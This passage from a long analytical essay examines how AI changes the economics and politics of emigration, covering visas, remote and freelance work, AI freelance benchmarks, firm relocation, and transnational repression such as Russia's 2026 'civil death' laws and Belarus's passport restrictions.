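Here θ is the chance that she could move, G is what she would gain and α is the cost of finding out whether she can. Suppose G is worth five years' income and θ is 2 per cent. Finding out is then worth a tenth of a year's income to her. She won't bother if it costs twice that, but she will if an AI model brings the cost close to zero. Of every 100 people in her position who look into it, 98 will learn that they can't go. AI can't create a visa for them, though it might raise θ slightly by finding one they had missed.

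Some of the increased desire to emigrate did lead to departures. Adema and colleagues found that emigration from Spanish municipalities rose as 3G arrived, but Spaniards can move to any other EU country without a visa. Their worldwide data exclude China, Iran and Ethiopia because they had no coverage maps for those countries. AI may have a smaller effect than 3G, since most of its users already had the internet, or a larger one, since people can use it to get answers about their own case.

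### More applications, more proof

Making it easier to apply doesn't increase the number of places. The United States issues 85,000 H-1B visas a year to new skilled workers at ordinary companies, and holds a lottery when there are too many applicants. Employers once had to prepare a full petition to enter, and they filed about 201,000 for the 2020 fiscal year. A short online form with a $10 fee then replaced the petition for entering the lottery. Entries rose to 274,000 for 2021 and 781,000 for 2024, when more than half were for people with several entries. The government responded by giving each person one chance, however many employers entered them, and later raised the fee to $215. Entries for 2026 fell to about 359,000.

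AI didn't cause that surge, but it could cause a similar one on routes that still require long forms and letters. If a route has a fixed quota, extra applications reduce everyone's chances. Asylum usually has no quota, so extra applications lengthen the queue, and governments then look for quicker ways to refuse people.

AI also makes a well-written statement weaker evidence that a claim is genuine. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all claims are genuine, and that 80 per cent of genuine applicants but only 20 per cent of the others can produce a detailed, coherent statement. An official who reads such a statement can be 80 per cent sure that the claim is genuine. If AI raises those shares to 95 and 90 per cent, she can be only 51 per cent sure. This change would help truthful applicants who write badly but hurt those who write well.

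Officials will probably rely more on evidence that AI can't easily fake, such as fingerprints, bank records, face-to-face interviews and digitally signed diplomas. An engineer with a salary account can supply most of these. A worker paid in cash has no bank history, and a journalist who fled at night may have left her papers behind. Higher fees would discourage frivolous applications, but they would price out low-wage workers first.

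### Will rich countries need fewer migrants?

The number of people a country admits depends partly on employers' demand for migrant workers, which may fall if machines can do the work. In 1964 the United States ended the Bracero programme, which had brought in nearly half a million Mexican farm workers a year. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found that farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost these workers than elsewhere. Farmers bought machines where they were available, as for tomatoes, and otherwise often grew less. AI could similarly replace workers in programming, translation and office work, where many skilled migrants now find jobs.

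The opposite argument is that ageing countries will still need immigrant workers. The European Union has fewer than three people of working age for each person over 65, and Eurostat expects about two by 2050. Old people need nurses and carers, whose work is physical and hard to automate. A study of Japanese nursing homes by Karen Eggleston and colleagues found that homes that adopted robots employed more care workers, mostly on flexible contracts, perhaps because the robots made the job less exhausting. Better robots might eventually reduce the need for carers, and taxes on AI profits could pay for pensions with fewer workers, but neither would provide enough carers soon.

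Ageing seems more likely to raise demand for migrant care workers, and automation to reduce demand for migrant office workers. That would reverse the usual advantage of educated migrants, although visas for remote workers, who bring a foreign salary with them, don't depend on local employers. But a shortage of workers doesn't guarantee visas. In July 2025 the United Kingdom stopped employers from recruiting new care workers abroad, when England's care sector had about 111,000 vacancies. The government put voters' desire for less immigration ahead of filling the jobs.

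## Earning a living after leaving

A migrant usually gives up one job before finding the next. She may spend months looking for work in a language she speaks badly, and employers may not recognise her training. Remote work prevents much of this loss because people can keep their jobs when they move. A programmer in Minsk who works online for a company in Amsterdam can move to Lisbon and be back at work within days. He loses little pay and doesn't need a Portuguese employer to sponsor him.

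An emigrant's income has to come from outside the country he is leaving, because his government can still reach his pay if he works for a firm at home. Since 2024, for example, Russia has taxed people who work from abroad for Russian companies at about the same rates as residents.

AI threatens this way of leaving. If a person can do a job from anywhere by sending text, code or images, an AI model can often do at least part of it.

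### Who can work from anywhere

In July 2026 Americans worked about a quarter of their paid days from home, according to WFH Research (2026), a group of economists who survey workers every month. Most people who work from home also go to an office and have to live near it, so only fully remote workers could emigrate without changing jobs. They made up about 11 per cent of full-time American employees in May, according to *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026), though the monthly figure ranged from 10 to 13 per cent in the first months of the year. Many of them couldn't move either, because an employee abroad can make a company liable for foreign taxes and subject to foreign payroll rules, and some companies forbid working from abroad.

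Remote work is no longer spreading quickly. In *The Global Persistence of Work from Home*, Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2025) surveyed graduates in 40 countries and found that home working had held steady at roughly one day a week since 2023. The survey did not include people without degrees, who are less likely to have jobs they can do at home. *Working from Home in 2025*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports 1.5 to 2 days a week in English-speaking countries and the lowest levels in Asia.

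### Remote-worker visas

By most counts, more than 50 governments offer visas to people with a foreign income. Holders pay rent and buy groceries but don't compete for local jobs, so these visas are politically easier to offer than ordinary work permits. As of 2026, their income requirements vary widely.

| Country | Minimum income | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | $1,500 a month, or $18,000 in savings | One year, renewable once |
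| Spain | Twice the Spanish minimum wage, about €2,850 a month | One to three years, renewable |
| Portugal | Four times the Portuguese minimum wage, €3,680 a month | Two years, renewable |
| Estonia | €4,500 a month | Up to one year |
| Japan | ¥10 million a year, about $65,000 | Six months, not renewable |

Brazil's threshold is the lowest of these, but still more than six times the average income per person in Bangladesh. The rules also exclude people who can't prove their earnings because clients pay them in cash, and people whose work is physical, such as cooks and nurses. Spain and Portugal ask for a certificate from the applicant's home country showing no criminal record. A government can keep a critic from getting one by refusing to issue it or by convicting her of a crime.

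Length of stay matters as much as income to someone who can't go home. Permits from Spain and Portugal can lead to permanent residence after five years. A dissident who enters Japan as a remote worker must find another country or claim asylum within six months.

### Earning abroad without leaving

Remote work can also let people earn money from abroad without leaving home. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshis who sell design, software and marketing work through websites such as Upwork and Fiverr. Most were students, and 18 supported their families fully or in part. Machine translation may bring more people into this work. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* that small businesses in places like Nairobi and Dhaka can use machine translation to bid for projects abroad.

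Foreign earnings may pay for a later departure, or make life at home comfortable enough to postpone one. They don't protect anyone from the police, and the government still controls the internet connection. In July 2024, Bangladesh's government shut down the internet for days during student protests, which cut freelancers off from their clients. Foreign companies can also cut off access to this work. Upwork stopped operating in Russia and Belarus in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, so freelancers there could keep using it only if they moved.

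### Freelance work after ChatGPT

Online freelance markets are a good place to look for early effects of AI, because clients hire for one short project at a time and can stop at any time. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed freelancers on Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and summarise the results in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. In the six to eight months after the release, people who sold copy-editing, proofreading and similar services won about 2 per cent fewer contracts a month and earned about 5 per cent less, compared with freelancers in less exposed work such as data entry. Designers had losses of the same size after image generators came out earlier in 2022.

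Another early study, by Ozge Demirci and colleagues, found a much larger effect. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports their finding that postings for writing and coding work that AI could do fell by 21 per cent relative to postings for more manual work. The results differ partly because Demirci's team counted the jobs clients advertised, while Hui and his co-authors counted the contracts each freelancer won. Many advertised jobs never lead to a hire, and when some freelancers leave the platform, the others share the remaining work.

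Within the exposed occupations, Hui and his co-authors found that freelancers with the best records lost more than the others, possibly because weaker competitors could now produce similar work with AI. Experience helped more in jobs that AI complements. Research by Ole Teutloff and colleagues, also described in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, found that demand rose for skilled workers in fields such as machine learning, while beginners in the same fields lost work.

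Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, extend the evidence to March 2026, using data on 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win from her profile and hourly rate, then measured how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the combined importance of education, experience and reputation fell by about 7.8 per cent in the job categories most exposed to AI, relative to a category with no exposure, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1 per cent. Demand also shifted towards cheaper workers, and the effects were largest near the end of the period.

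These percentages measure how well profiles predict hiring, so they don't translate directly into lost income. Siddiq and Zhang also saw each profile only as it stood in March 2026, so their data leave out people who had closed their accounts by then. Still, a good rating on a foreign platform, a credential that a home government can't cancel, now seems to count for less, and low living costs for more. This matters to someone planning to leave, because a programmer who moves from Dhaka to Berlin has to charge more to pay his rent, just as clients are becoming more sensitive to price.

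The most recent counts show a broad fall in work. Vollna, which tracks freelance postings, examined more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. Postings fell by 32 per cent in writing, 27 per cent in IT and networking and 20 per cent in translation, according to *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by another 29.3 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for the whole market. These figures have no comparison group, so some of the fall may have other causes, such as clients moving to another platform. Upwork's managers have blamed AI for part of the fall, saying it was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

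Clients budget more for new kinds of work that involve AI, according to a study by OpenAI and Upwork presented in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed budgets in the study were about 52 per cent higher than for similar projects, but advertised hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher. Hourly contracts related to AI also involved about 41 per cent more hours. Freelancers who get these projects may earn more in total, mainly by working longer.

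### How much of the work AI can finish

The Remote Labor Index directly measures whether AI can replace a freelancer. It consists of 240 real projects, such as a floor plan, an animated advertisement and a web application. Clients had paid professionals a total of $144,000 for the 240 projects. An AI model gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects.

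By July 2026 the best score was 15.8 per cent, for Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the current rate is probably higher. The models did about as well on jobs that had taken a professional many hours as on shorter ones, so long projects offered no protection from automation.

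A success rate of 15.8 per cent is too low for a client to give AI every project. The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on most projects. If every attempt used the full $150, each acceptable result would cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), while the average project had cost $600. AI would then save money only if the client could tell which projects it would do well, or if the price of running it fell. A person also has to check the results, because the testers' automated judge accepted 17.9 per cent of the work by another model, GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted only 6.25 per cent.

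Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession. This is more reassuring for an employee than for a freelancer on another continent, who mostly sells projects of that kind. An employee answers colleagues' questions, remembers why a system works as it does and deals with whatever comes up that day.

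AI can also reduce a freelancer's income by doing only part of a job. One developer told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70 per cent of a program with AI, then get stuck and hire a fairly senior person to finish it.

### Translators and bilingual workers

Languages are among the few skills that almost every migrant brings, and educated refugees have often found their first job as interpreters. Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied how machine translation affected this kind of work in 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more. Placebo tests, which look for the same effect where translation software should have had none, supported the result.

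Frey estimates the loss at about 28,000 translator jobs that would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023, which is a lot for an occupation that employed fewer than 80,000 people in the country in 2023. Other employers also became less likely to ask for foreign languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German, though demand held up better in IT and engineering. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) presents the same findings. Nearly all of this happened before language models became good translators.

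The same software helps a newcomer who doesn't speak the local language. A programmer can read his team's messages in translation, and a shopkeeper can deal with suppliers. The study doesn't measure this benefit, because it covers employers who wanted foreign languages, not immigrants who spoke poor English. The benefit is probably smaller in jobs such as nursing, where people have to talk quickly and understand each other reliably.

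### When the move stops paying

Hasan's interviews suggest how a tool that makes each freelancer faster can leave all of them poorer. A graphic designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and now takes AI at most 15 minutes. If only one designer had such a tool, she could sell many more logos at the old price, but her competitors and clients have it too. One freelancer said that a client had offered her less, claiming "I can do this with AI, too". In one community of designers, an unwritten rule against selling a logo for less than five dollars broke down, and some now charge one to three dollars. At three dollars each, a designer would have to sell 500 logos a month to meet Brazil's visa threshold.

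In what Hasan calls the "adoption bind," each freelancer uses AI to keep up, and pay for the work then falls. Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, and the freelancer who told Hasan about the five-dollar rule blamed inexperienced competitors first, then design websites and AI. The interviews show how this can happen but not how common it is.

The same process can decide whether a move is affordable. Suppose a programmer can't sell to foreign clients from home because the platforms have left his country. His local job leaves him €4,000 a year after living costs. If he moves, he can sell small software projects to foreign clients, but tax and living costs will take €28,000 a year. Moving costs €15,000, including fares, fees and lost savings, and he wants to earn this back within three years. If E is his yearly income from foreign clients, the move pays when

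3 × (E − 28,000 − 4,000) > 15,000

which means that E has to be above €37,000. All these figures are invented, and for simplicity his tax stays the same when his income changes.

| Situation | Projects a year | Price per project | Yearly income (E) | Gain from moving over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | €400 | €40,000 | €9,000 |
| AI raises his output by half | 150 | €400 | €60,000 | €69,000 |
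| The price also halves | 150 | €200 | €30,000 | −€21,000 |

If he uses AI and the price per project stays the same, moving becomes very attractive. At 150 projects a year, moving stops paying once the price falls below about €247, a drop of 38 per cent. If the price halves, he has to finish and sell 185 projects a year for moving to pay. That is 85 per cent more than before AI, and clients may not want that many.

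The fall in price also affects which visas he can get. Before AI he earned about €3,300 a month, which met the income requirement for Spain but not for Portugal or Estonia. The increase in output raises his income to €5,000, enough for all three. After the price halves, he earns €2,500 and qualifies for none of them.

He has reasons to leave besides money. In the last case, leaving costs him €7,000 a year, and he might gladly pay that to live under a better government. A journalist facing prison would certainly pay it if she had the money.

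The result changes if he can serve the same foreign clients from home. If living at home costs €12,000 a year, he is €16,000 a year better off staying than moving, and he also avoids the €15,000 cost of the move. Over three years, staying leaves him €63,000 better off, whatever the price of his work. In that case AI affects whether he can afford to leave, but not how much leaving costs him.

A salaried engineer is safer than this freelancer, at least for a while, because his employer can't renegotiate his pay with every task. Beginners are in the weakest position. Many used to build a record with small, simple projects, but these are disappearing fastest, and without a record it is hard to get the larger projects that would meet a visa threshold.

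### Firms that run on AI

A company could also leave a country more easily if AI did most of its work. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* asks whether AI will do for office work what the shipping container did for manufacturing. Staff, managers and customers now tie companies to particular places. If AI agents did more of the work, a company could move more of its labour between data centres and choose a country for its cheap electricity, plentiful computing power and light regulation. Governments would then have to compete harder for companies.

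The magazine's example of such competition is Delaware, the legal home of many American companies. The state gets about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes. Since 2022, a company has been able to leave with the approval of a simple majority of shareholders instead of all of them. Tesla and SpaceX have since re-registered in Texas. But such a move mainly changes which state's law governs disputes between managers and shareholders. Tesla didn't have to move its factories, and it remains under US federal law.

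*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers a much harder case, a leading AI developer that wants to escape the American government. Redwood argues that the president could stop the company without asking Congress. Export rules already cover advanced AI chips, even when a company ships its own chips abroad without selling them. An emergency powers law also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if he declares an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. Breaking either law can lead to prison.

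The company couldn't leave secretly either. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a leading developer would need to move millions. If the company abandoned its chips and started again abroad, the US government could press chip makers not to supply it and could cut it off from every bank that does business in the United States. The company would also have to leave its models behind or take them illegally. Redwood Research concludes that such companies can't credibly threaten to leave, although some have made that threat to try to prevent regulation.

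Nobody has tested the argument in the United States, and it depends on political will as well as law. A president who liked the company, or its new host country, might let it leave. A court has ruled against using emergency powers to impose tariffs, though Redwood Research considers this a different matter because tariffs are taxes and not outright restrictions. The closest real case supports Redwood's view. Beijing reversed the sale of the AI company Manus to Meta, even though Manus had already moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.

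The case for mobility is stronger for most companies, which are not frontier developers. A bookkeeping service that rents AI models by the hour owns no chips and has no secrets that a defence ministry wants. Its owner can open an account with another data centre in an afternoon. He still depends on whoever supplies the models, and a supplier in the United States or China has to obey its own government. He can reduce this dependence by downloading a model's weights and running it on computers he rents in a country he trusts, since the model's supplier cannot then switch it off.

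### Wealth held in a company

Leaving is easier for a business owner when more of the company's value survives the move. Suppose two owners each have a company worth €10 million. One has a factory and must sell it in a hurry for half its value, so he leaves with €5 million. The other uses AI to run an online bookkeeping service, and 80 per cent of its business comes from customers abroad who stay with him. He keeps a company worth about €8 million and doesn't need to find a buyer before he leaves.

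However, a company that is easy to move may also be easy to copy. Competitors can rent the same AI models and force the owner's prices down, just as other designers forced down the price of a logo. Companies often rely on local advantages to protect their profits, such as a mining licence, a contract with the city's hospitals or a shop on a busy street. AI does little to help an owner leave if his wealth depends on these advantages, and the officials who issue the licence know that he would struggle to go.

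Founders of frontier AI companies can leave more easily than their companies can. Redwood Research thinks American controls probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their private money. A founder who sold her shares before a dispute could take the proceeds, subject to tax. If she still held the shares, most of her fortune would depend on chips, contracts and bank accounts that the government could keep in the country.

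## The home state's reach after departure

Even after an emigrant has found a home and an income abroad, the government she left may still have power over her parents and flat back home and the renewal of her passport. When a government surveils, threatens or attacks its people living abroad, researchers call it transnational repression.

The home state's reach can lower two terms in the rough rule for deciding whether to leave: V, the value of life abroad, and s, the share of savings she keeps after the move. With the earlier figures, an attempt made sense if its chance of success was above 0.46. If harassment cuts V from 10 to 7, the threshold rises to 0.60. If the government also takes everything she owns, it rises to 0.75. An attempt with four steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, would then no longer make sense, because its overall chance is only 0.66.

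### Physical attacks and what the count omits

Freedom House keeps the best-known count of physical attacks, detentions and deportations used in transnational repression. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) records 126 direct physical incidents in 2025, including assassinations, assaults, kidnappings, 49 detentions and 48 unlawful deportations. That brings the total since 2014 to 1,375, involving at least 54 governments. China was responsible for the most incidents in 2025, followed by Vietnam and Russia (The Jakarta Post, *Transnational repression worsened last year*, 2026).

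Freedom House counted fewer incidents of transnational repression in 2025 than in 2024, for which *Mass Incidents Mark Dramatic Year of Transnational Repression* (2025) lists 160. Neither total is strong evidence of a trend, because one mass deportation can change a year's count a lot. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China after holding them for over a decade, although other countries had offered to take them. If Freedom House counted each man separately, they made up most of the unlawful deportations it recorded that year.

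More than half of the 2025 incidents took place in South-East Asia and East Africa, where governments help one another, and only 14 took place in Europe. Kenya's foreign minister admitted that his country's police had helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye, who had come to Nairobi for a book launch. A dissident who can't get a visa for a distant democracy may have to stay in a neighbouring country whose police work with her home country's.

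The count leaves out spyware, online threats, pressure on relatives, refused passports and frozen bank accounts, which probably affect far more people. It also leaves out deportees whose fate is unknown. The United States has sent dozens of asylum seekers back to Iran, including Christian converts and protesters, and Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan could not find out what happened to them. An exile also can't use the total to work out how much danger she is in, because nobody knows how many politically active exiles there are.

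In at least 11 of the 2025 cases, governments used notices from Interpol, which passes police requests between its 196 member countries. Interpol generally presumes that requests are valid, and a task force of 45 people reviews more than 10,000 wanted-person notices a year. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Interpol added checks on Russian requests but still approved 90 per cent of them, according to leaked documents. Mistakes can last for years, as when Croatia detained the Turkmen activist Aya Niyazova on an Interpol notice in 2022 and Polish border guards detained her again in 2025 because of the same notice.

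### Spyware, relatives and impersonation

Much of the surveillance of exiles works without AI. Pegasus spyware gives its operator access to a person's phone from another country. In *Automating Repression Beyond Borders*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), Harrison and Wisniak (2026) note that AI is not currently a fundamental part of Pegasus. They also describe an activist from Yemen who had moved to Belgium. Someone hacked her device and leaked her wedding photos, in which she wore no hijab. People then attacked her online, and she eventually did less advocacy.

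A government can reach an exile's relatives at home more easily than the exile. China has threatened to detain the families of Uyghurs abroad to control what those Uyghurs do there. When police in Xinjiang question people about absent relatives, the answers can also help them make such threats. Abdullah Alaoudh, the son of a jailed Saudi cleric, got out of Saudi Arabia, but 19 members of his family are under unofficial travel bans.

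Harrison and Wisniak's report, which they call exploratory, covers both documented and hypothetical uses of AI. The clearest documented cases involve fake content. Campaign for Uyghurs, an American organisation, says the Chinese government used a deepfake, a realistic AI-made video, to discredit its director, Rushan Abbas. The research company Graphika found a pro-Chinese network posting videos of AI-generated people. A Chinese marketing firm also ran at least 72 fake news sites, some of which attacked a German researcher who studies Xinjiang. Harrison and Wisniak say only that AI was "likely" involved in that campaign.

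The evidence on AI surveillance of exiles is thinner. A government could match faces in a photograph of a protest in Berlin against its passport database, or use AI to map who knows whom in a diaspora. Harrison and Wisniak describe both as possibilities but give no confirmed case of either. They think the public record understates the use of AI because the surveillance is secret and victims take risks by reporting it. That is plausible, but how much AI contributes is still unknown.

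OpenAI has better evidence about some campaigns because it can see what their operators typed into ChatGPT. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The effort seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff. Lyngaas reports in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that, in one case, operators allegedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States that their public statements had broken the law. In another, they forged American county court documents to get material removed from social media, but Taiwan News reports that they never fully carried out the plan.

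ChatGPT's known role was mostly clerical. It refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the status reports suggest that the operators went ahead without its help.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to use AI against an exile. People using accounts that probably came from China asked ChatGPT for public information about Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", and for short insults to post at his team's account. The models refused to write personal attacks. They mainly used the accounts to try to stir up American anger about data centres, and OpenAI judged that this campaign and a related one had little real-world reach, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026).

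Audience size is a poor measure of harassment, though, because a threat can work even if only its target sees it, unlike a post meant to change American opinion. OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own models, and an operator can privately run a different model if ChatGPT refuses a request.

### Russia's "civil death" laws

In 2026 Russia adopted two laws that let it punish exiles almost entirely through its own banks, registries and consulates. Vladimir Putin signed them on 4 August, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Targeting Exiled Russians Convicted in Absentia* (2026). One introduces "temporary restrictive measures" against people abroad who evade punishment, and the other amends 11 existing laws to match.

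Meduza's *Russia passes ‘civil death’ legislation to freeze exiled critics’ money* explains that any criminal conviction can qualify, from terrorism to copyright infringement. Lesser, "administrative" offences qualify only for breaking the rules for "foreign agents" (people whom the state declares to be under foreign influence), taking part in an "undesirable" organisation, "discrediting" the army, or calling for sanctions on Russia or for violations of its territorial integrity. On paper, the measures can apply to foreigners too.

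The restrictions can start the day after a conviction or penalty takes legal effect, once the authorities confirm that the person is abroad and evading it, according to *Путин ввел ограничения для скрывающихся за рубежом нарушителей* (2026) in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper. The Justice Ministry decides each case and keeps a public register. Meduza lists the security service, police, bailiffs, tax office and prosecutors as bodies that can nominate people, while The Moscow Times says the prosecutor general can add names directly.

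There are fourteen measures.

| Area | What a person on the register faces |
|---|---|
| Money | Frozen funds and other assets, no online bank transfers, no loans |
| Property | No registration of real estate rights or vehicles |
| Work | No registration as a sole trader or as self-employed, no new licences and suspension of old ones |
| Documents and services | No online state services or electronic signature, hardly any notarial services, few consular services, limits on the right to drive |
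| Representation | Nobody in Russia may act for the person under a power of attorney |

Because registration is blocked, an exile can't sell a flat in Moscow or have her sister sell it for her. Any income she still has in Russia goes into a special rouble account, which a bank can open without her consent. The state can take what she owes it from this account, and a commission can grant an allowance to close relatives who have no income. Consulates will still certify that she is alive, but they will not issue her a new passport, register her marriage, visit her if she is arrested or accept an application to give up Russian citizenship.

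The government justifies the laws by saying that punishment should be inevitable. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house of parliament, denied that the laws persecute the opposition and called the people concerned traitors. Vasily Piskarev, who helped write the laws, said that Western countries had refused more than 100 Russian extradition requests in the past year, including 29 for people he called corrupt and 23 for people he called terrorists. The deputy justice minister, Oleg Sviridenko, said the main law was "neither excessive nor a violation of constitutional rights".

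Amnesty International's *Russia* (2026) calls the legislation an attempt to punish people who have left and continue to criticise the authorities. First Department, a Russian group that defends people accused of treason, says the legislation in practice strips these critics of citizenship, according to T-invariant's *Chronicle of the Persecution of Scientists No. 35* (2026). OSW, a research centre in Warsaw, argues in *Russia* (2026) that it violates several provisions of Russia's constitution.

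The list of administrative offences covers a man who is fined for criticising the army, but not one who moves abroad without paying a speeding fine. Any government may reasonably want to collect damages from a fugitive fraudster who still owns a flat in the country, but that doesn't explain this choice of offences. Pyotr Tolstoy, a deputy speaker, was open about the purpose, writing that "the wallet is a liberal's most sensitive organ", according to Liudmila Listrovaya's *How Putin Erases Dissidents and Critics* (Journal of Democracy, 2026).

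A person can have the measures lifted by returning to Russia, getting the penalty overturned or complying with it. Most of the administrative fines are between 30,000 and 50,000 roubles, so in theory some exiles could pay and get off the register, but anyone who kept criticising the war could expect another fine.

The register is short so far, with 12 names when the ministry published it in October, beginning with the former oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, according to Meduza's *Russia’s deputy justice minister defends a new blacklist* (2026). Each entry includes the person's date of birth, taxpayer number and pension insurance number. OSW expects that the resulting lack of valid documents could affect several thousand people within a few years.

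If exiles are accused of acting "against Russia's interests", a separate law in force since 1 September lets the authorities seize their property and bank funds before any court has ruled, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law to Seize Property of Exiled Dissidents Before Trial* (2026). T-invariant reports that the authorities are also freezing more accounts on suspicion alone.

Listrovaya points out that Russia can enforce the restrictions without agents abroad or help from the host country. It doesn't need AI either. Alexei Zhuravlev, a member of parliament, said that an entry in the register automatically triggers the blocks, much as a military summons triggers a travel ban. Obtaining the convictions takes longer, and AI could speed that up by scanning exiles' posts and drafting the charges, but there is no public evidence that Russia uses it this way.

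The harm from the restrictions depends on what a person left behind. Before the laws took effect, Meduza advised readers at risk to sell their cars and flats if they could and to get a second passport. An engineer who had already sold his property would lose little money, but he would still need a passport.

### Passports that expire abroad

Belarus does not let its citizens renew their passports abroad, whether or not they have been convicted of anything. In September 2023, a presidential decree barred its consulates from renewing them. *No Way In or Out* (Slipowitz, White and Gorokhovskaia, 2024), the Freedom House report on travel restrictions, estimates that about 300,000 Belarusians live abroad. Many fled the repression that followed the mass protests of 2020 and could go to prison if they went home to renew a passport.

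The harm builds up slowly as passports expire. If passports last ten years and expiry dates are evenly spread, about 30,000 of these people lose a valid passport each year. Belarusian exiles also have trouble registering babies, getting the papers they need to marry and controlling property at home. Hanna, an activist in Britain, had asked for a new passport even before the decree, and the embassy told her to collect it in Belarus if she had nothing to be afraid of.

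At least 12 countries restrict consular services in order to control people abroad. Uyghurs in Turkey who tried to renew their passports were offered one-way travel documents to China. Saudi officials told Alaoudh, who was in the United States, to collect his passport in Saudi Arabia, and the embassy issued him a one-way plane ticket overnight. Getting a ticket had taken months when he was a student on a Saudi scholarship.

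An exile whose passport expires can lose her residence permit, her bank account or a job that requires travel. A host country can issue her a substitute, as states did with the Nansen passport, but it may refuse.

### Help from the host country and from technology

Some host governments protect exiles well. In October 2025, French police moved the founder of a Russian prisoners' rights group between safe houses until they could arrest the suspects in a possible plot to kill him. In 2026, Spain gave asylum to two Salvadoran lawyers whom El Salvador had pursued through Interpol. But Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan note that very few people get police protection and everyone else has to spend their own time and money on security.

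One part of a host government may also deport exiles while another protects them. American prosecutors won a conviction in 2025 over a plot to murder an Iranian activist. The same year, American immigration officials deported a Russian dissident and a Russian army deserter, and Russia promptly arrested both.

Encrypted messaging helps exiles keep in touch with home. With end-to-end encryption, only the two phones hold the keys, so neither the phone company nor the app's owner can read what an exile writes to her mother. Encryption doesn't protect their messages if either phone has spyware, or if police make the mother unlock hers. A government can also block the app, as Russia did with Signal in 2024.

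AI makes it cheaper for exiles to publish. Meduza, a Russian news outlet based in Latvia, uses an AI model to translate articles into English, and an editor reviews every draft. It produced its English report on the new blacklist this way. Venezuelan newsrooms used AI-generated presenters in 2024 so that no reporter had to appear on screen, and exiles who fear for relatives at home could do the same. These tools let a small newsroom reach more people, but they don't restore its editor's access to a frozen bank account.

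### Whether exiles fall silent or people stay at home

An exile can often avoid the worst of this by keeping quiet, so a threat that applies only to people who speak out reduces the value of leaving by no more than what speaking out is worth to them. Suppose life abroad is worth 10 to both the engineer and the journalist, but speaking freely accounts for 1 of the engineer's 10 and 6 of the journalist's. If the threat silences both, the minimum chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile rises from 0.46 for both to 0.50 for the engineer and 0.86 for the journalist. A real journalist may also face prison at home, which would make leaving worth much more to her and could easily outweigh the loss.

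The known cases fit this account. CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression* reports that many targets went into exile to continue work they could no longer do at home, and that governments pursue them to silence them. Harrison and Wisniak cite a finding that 40 per cent of women journalists who reported digital threats or harassment had stopped covering certain stories, though this figure is not limited to exiles. The activist from Yemen cut back her work but stayed in Belgium.

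Belarus's decree also applies to people who don't speak out, so it could discourage anyone from leaving. OSW thinks the Russian laws are also meant to discourage emigration. But there seems to be no study of whether either policy has reduced departures, and someone who fears losing a flat may sell it before leaving. Refusing passports doesn't reliably bring people back. Mariya, the wife of a Belarusian political prisoner, told Freedom House that she would stay in Lithuania, although her documents were precarious, because she feared prison at home.

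## Whether the threat to leave still restrains governments

An exile who stops speaking out puts little pressure on the government she left. Her departure may still help the people who stayed if their rulers fear that others will follow. In the eighteenth century, several writers hoped that a similar fear would restrain Europe's kings, though most were thinking of money leaving the country rather than people.

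### Wealth that kings could not seize

A king could easily find and take land, but trade created what the French philosopher Montesquieu called movable wealth, such as cash, ships, company shares and bills of exchange. A bill of exchange was a written order to pay a sum in another place, so a merchant could use one to send his fortune abroad. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) describes how Montesquieu welcomed the invention, because a king who tried to seize property would now find little to take and so had to govern more wisely. In 1778 the former French minister Turgot applied the same argument to people. He wrote that European governments would have to be "just and enlightened" now that America offered the oppressed a refuge.

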